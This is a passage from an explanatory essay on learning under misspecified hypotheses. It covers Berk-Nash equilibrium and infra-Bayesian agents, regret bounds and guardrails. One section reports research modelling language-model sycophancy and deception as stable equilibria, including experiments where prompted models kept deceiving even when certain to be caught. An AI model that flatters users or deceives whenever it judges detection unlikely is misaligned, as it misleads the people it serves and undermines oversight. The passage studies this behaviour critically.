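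Esponda and Pouzo call a steady state of this kind a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Let $\sigma(x)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $x$, $Q(\cdot \mid x)$ the true distribution of what follows, and $Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ the distribution that hypothesis $\theta$ predicts. The misfit of $\theta$ is its KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the agent's own actions:

$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\, D\big(Q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

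The strategy $\sigma$ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief that gives all its probability to the hypotheses with the smallest misfit. This extends Berk's theorem by letting the misfit depend on the agent's behaviour, so errors about actions the agent never takes have no weight. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium, and that if behaviour converges, it converges to one.

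In another of their examples, a firm can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, so its average revenue is 68 or 20. The firm believes average sales equal $a - b \times \text{price}$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. The correct values, 42 and 4, are outside these ranges. The table shows what the firm comes to believe under three pricing strategies.

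| Strategy | Best-fitting $a$ and $b$ | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge 2 | 40 and 3 | 68 | 100 |
| Always charge 10 | Several pairs, such as 37 and 3.5 | 60 | 20 |
| Charge 10 once in 36 periods | 40 and 3.33 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A firm that always charges 2 comes to expect to earn more by charging 10, and vice versa. The only equilibrium is the last row, where the firm loses 48 each time it charges 10. If charging 10 stood for a dangerous action, the firm would keep returning to it no matter how much data it had.

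### Sycophancy, hallucination and deception as equilibria

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use this theory to explain failures of language models. They begin with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model can agree with a user's mistake, which earns a positive rating with probability $p_S$, or correct it, which earns one with probability $p_H$. The model's hypotheses allow only one number, $\theta$. Agreeing succeeds with probability $\theta$ and correcting with probability $1-\theta$, so the model can't represent a world where both usually succeed or both usually fail. If it agrees a share $\pi$ of the time, the best-fitting value is

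$$\theta^* = \pi\,p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H)$$

and the model prefers to agree when this is above one half.

Suppose agreeing succeeds 60% of the time and correcting 80%. A model that always corrects predicts that corrections succeed 80% of the time, so it keeps correcting. A model that always agrees has $\theta^* = 0.6$ and predicts that corrections succeed only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. A little exploration doesn't change this. If the model corrects the user 10% of the time, $\theta^*$ is 0.56, and it predicts that corrections succeed 44% of the time, even though 80% of the corrections it tried succeeded. It would have to correct users more than a quarter of the time before it predicted that correcting works better than agreeing.

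If both actions succeed less than half the time, neither is an equilibrium and the model switches between them. Honesty is the only possible outcome when $p_H$ is above one half and $p_S$ is below it. With a correctly specified model, $p_H > p_S$ would be enough.

Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to hallucination, with a fluent false answer in place of agreeing and a truthful answer in place of correcting. The model therefore may not become truthful just because raters prefer the truth. This explanation depends on their assumption that the model treats fluency and accuracy as opposite ends of one scale.

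Their account of deception concerns the risk of getting caught. Honesty earns a reward of 10, while deception earns 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it fails, so deception is worthwhile when the risk is below 45%. The agent considers only risks within a certain interval. If the whole interval is below 45%, the agent keeps deceiving even if it gets caught every time. If the whole interval is above 45%, the agent never deceives. If the interval includes 45%, honesty can persist, but an honest agent gathers no data about the risk, so nothing rules out the optimistic beliefs that would make it try deception.

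Xu and colleagues recommend designing agents that cannot represent low estimates of such risks. This amounts to choosing a false prior whose errors are safe, and designers would need to know in advance which risks to exaggerate.

The experiments tested the theory on six language models, which newer ones have since overtaken. In the sycophancy experiment, a simulated user stated a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. The prompt told the model to maximise user satisfaction and showed it the last ten rounds. Across 100 combinations of $p_S$ and $p_H$, behaviour mostly followed the theory. The models rarely agreed when only honesty usually succeeded, and nearly always agreed when only agreement usually succeeded. Results varied most between runs when both responses usually succeeded or both usually failed, and the models switched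 between responses most often when both usually failed. But a model that repeats whatever has mostly worked, and switches when its current response mostly fails, would produce the same pattern without confusing honesty with disagreement.

The deception experiment is weaker evidence about models' own beliefs, because the prompts supplied those beliefs. One prompt told models to put the risk of getting caught below 10% and rarely change this estimate, even after failures. Models with this prompt deceived nearly every time, even when they were certain to get caught. Models told that the risk was above 90% and that safety came first almost never deceived, even when there was no risk. A third prompt told models to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. Models with this prompt deceived less as the true risk rose, but often didn't stop completely when it was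 above 45%. These results could all be ordinary instruction-following, so they are weak evidence that training gives models such rigid beliefs.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

The firm's hypotheses had to predict sales at both prices, although it needed only a modest fact about one price. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (online name Diffractor) have developed since 2020, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* presents it as a framework for agents that do not or cannot consider their true environment possible when they start learning.

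Diffractor and Vanessa's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* gives the example of the hypothesis that every other bit in a sequence is 0. This hypothesis is a credal set, a closed set of probability distributions that also contains every mixture of its members. It contains all distributions under which every other bit is 0, whatever probabilities they assign to the rest. If a process too complex for the agent to model produces the remaining bits, every complete hypothesis the agent has is false, but this partial one is true.

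The agent values each policy at its lowest expected reward across the distributions in the set, and picks the policy with the highest such value. It can also have a prior over several credal sets. It then averages over the sets as a Bayesian would and assumes the worst only within each set. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also planned for the worst case, but its hypotheses were complete world-models.

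Suppose the firm adopts the hypothesis that a price of 2 sells at least 30 units on average, and assumes nothing about a price of 10. This hypothesis is true because the real average is 34, whereas every demand curve in the firm's old class was false. Charging 2 guarantees at least 60 on average, while charging 10 guarantees nothing because sales might be zero. The firm therefore always charges 2 and earns 68 on average, the most it can. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) considers a class of similar hypotheses. Each one recommends one action in each situation, sets a minimum on how well that action turns out, and assumes nothing about how other actions turn out.

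Credal sets also give a precise meaning to the partial theories that Bengio and colleagues wanted to use in a guardrail. A theory of chemistry, for example, would be the credal set of all distributions that agree with its predictions about chemistry, whatever they predict about unrelated subjects such as elections. This definition alone doesn't bound harm.

### Why the agent must remember what it would have earned

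An agent with a credal set could update by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. Diffractor and Vanessa use two environments to show why this goes wrong. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

| Coin | Agent's answer | Reward in "Copy" | Reward in "Reverse Heads" |
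|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | "Heads" | 1 | 0 |
| Heads | "Tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | "Heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails | "Tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

If the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which is better in Copy and makes no difference in Reverse Heads. Before the toss, a plan to say "tails" however the coin lands is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads, so it guarantees 0.5. A plan to name the side that comes up is worth 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, so it guarantees only 0.25. The agent should therefore plan to say "tails" however the coin lands.

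Now the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so separate updating keeps both in the set. Either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by keeping track of what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. That possibility contributed 0.5 to the plan's value in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Saying "tails" after heads adds 0 in Copy and 0.5 in Reverse Heads, for totals of 0.5 and 0.75. Saying "heads" adds 0.5 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, for totals of 1 and 0.25. The worst case is again 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", so the agent says "tails" as planned.

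Formally, each member of the set needs a probability distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and it values a reward function $f$ at

$$\lambda\,E_\mu[f] + b$$

After an observation, the agent discards the histories that the observation rules out and adds their contribution to $b$. It then rescales all members of the set together, which preserves differences between them that would be lost if each were updated separately. If the set has only one member, the offset and scale affect every action equally, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

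### What learning can guarantee

An agent with several credal sets still has to learn which one is true. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies this for slot machines where each arm has an unknown credal set of outcomes. In every round the agent picks an arm and an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set. If $V^*$ is the highest reward per round that any arm guarantees, the agent's regret over $T$ rounds is

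$$R_T = T\,V^* - E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$. Kosoy proves an upper limit on regret for certain classes of hypotheses. For a large class, regret grows only as the square root of $T$. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a learner that achieves nearly this rate with feasible computation in one special case. The learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible and picks the arm with the best worst case within that region. It enlarges the region when the outcomes it observes fall too far outside. It may never learn the full credal set, but it doesn't need to learn about outcomes the adversary never uses. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a weaker limit that grows as $T^{2/3}$, and the AI model GPT-6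 Astra improved it to roughly $\sqrt{T}$.

These limits compare the agent's earnings with what the true hypothesis guarantees, which may be much less than the agent could earn. If charging 10 brought in 200, the firm would still have no regret for charging 2 forever, because its hypothesis guarantees nothing about the higher price.

### The first working agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first infra-Bayesian learning agent. They started by giving it a single ordinary prior, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits, as the theory requires.

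In their next test, the first arm paid off with a probability between 30% and 70% and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%. The probabilities could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees at least a 40% chance of a payoff. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, so some chose the first arm. These Bayesian agents were easy to beat, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

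They also tested Newcomb's problem, where a predictor that knows the agent's policy fills a box with \$10 if it predicts the agent will leave a visible \$1 behind. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, leaving the dollar earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $11 - 10\alpha$. The agent correctly left the dollar when $\alpha$ was above 0.55. It had nothing to learn, because the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

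The most informative test used two arms with success rates of 30% and 70%, and the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the better arm also carried an occasional penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm was better but not to whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents assigned probabilities to both, and chose arms either greedily or by Thompson sampling. Regret here is measured against the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

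| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson, prior of 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson, prior of 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
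| 1% | Greedy, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, it did much worse than either Bayesian. It had learned which arm was better but avoided it, because that arm would be the trap in a risky world.

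The figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trap. If that is the setup, always choosing the better arm loses 960 in a risky world, and always choosing the worse one loses 40 in a safe world. Always choosing the worse arm is then better on average only if more than about 4% of worlds are risky.

Every agent's hypotheses in this test included the true world, so the test doesn't show what happens when it is missing. The Bayesian agents that failed had given risky worlds a probability of 1% when the correct figure was 99%. An infra-Bayesian agent whose credal set contained only safe worlds would also have kept pulling the trapped arm.

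### A true hypothesis that is also useful

Infra-Bayesianism therefore still needs a grain of truth. Kosoy and Pathak assume that the class contains a correct hypothesis and that the adversary stays within it. If the firm's sales at the low price averaged 25, the hypothesis that they average at least 30 would be false and its guarantee of 60 would fail.

Its defenders reply that a rough but true description of the world is much easier to include than a complete one. Designers can always include a credal set that contains every distribution, which is certainly true but guarantees nothing. It is harder to find a set that is both true and narrow enough to be useful. Suppose the true probability of harm from an action is 60%. A guardrail with a credal set from 1% to 3% would approve the action, as the guardrail with two wrong theories did. A guardrail with a set from 0% to 100% for every action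 would block everything.

Another objection is that worst-case reasoning makes an agent too cautious, but an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. Sensible people don't plan around the chance that they will have a fatal stroke in the next few seconds whatever they do. The agent needn't either, because one of its hypotheses can put a low upper limit on that chance. If the limit is correct, the agent can learn to rely on it.

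But it can't learn such a limit for an action nobody has tried, like pressing the button beside the coin, so it must either rely on a limit the designers built in or leave the button alone. Learning by trial also remains dangerous. In the mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent still had catastrophes in 4% of runs, because it had to pull the arms to find out which one to avoid.

Computation is a further obstacle. Kosoy and Pathak's efficient learner requires the possible arms and outcomes to form balls and the hypotheses to be linear constraints. If the outcomes instead form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart), finding the best arm is NP-hard even when the agent knows the true hypothesis, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. This problem is also NP-hard if the arms form a general shape with flat faces, or if the constraints are slightly more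 complicated. Kosoy and Pathak also give a case where finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning the hypothesis is hard.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* extends the theory to some problems with many steps but doesn't address how much computation they take. The agent built by Aryal and colleagues handles only small hypothesis sets and decisions that don't affect later situations. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.
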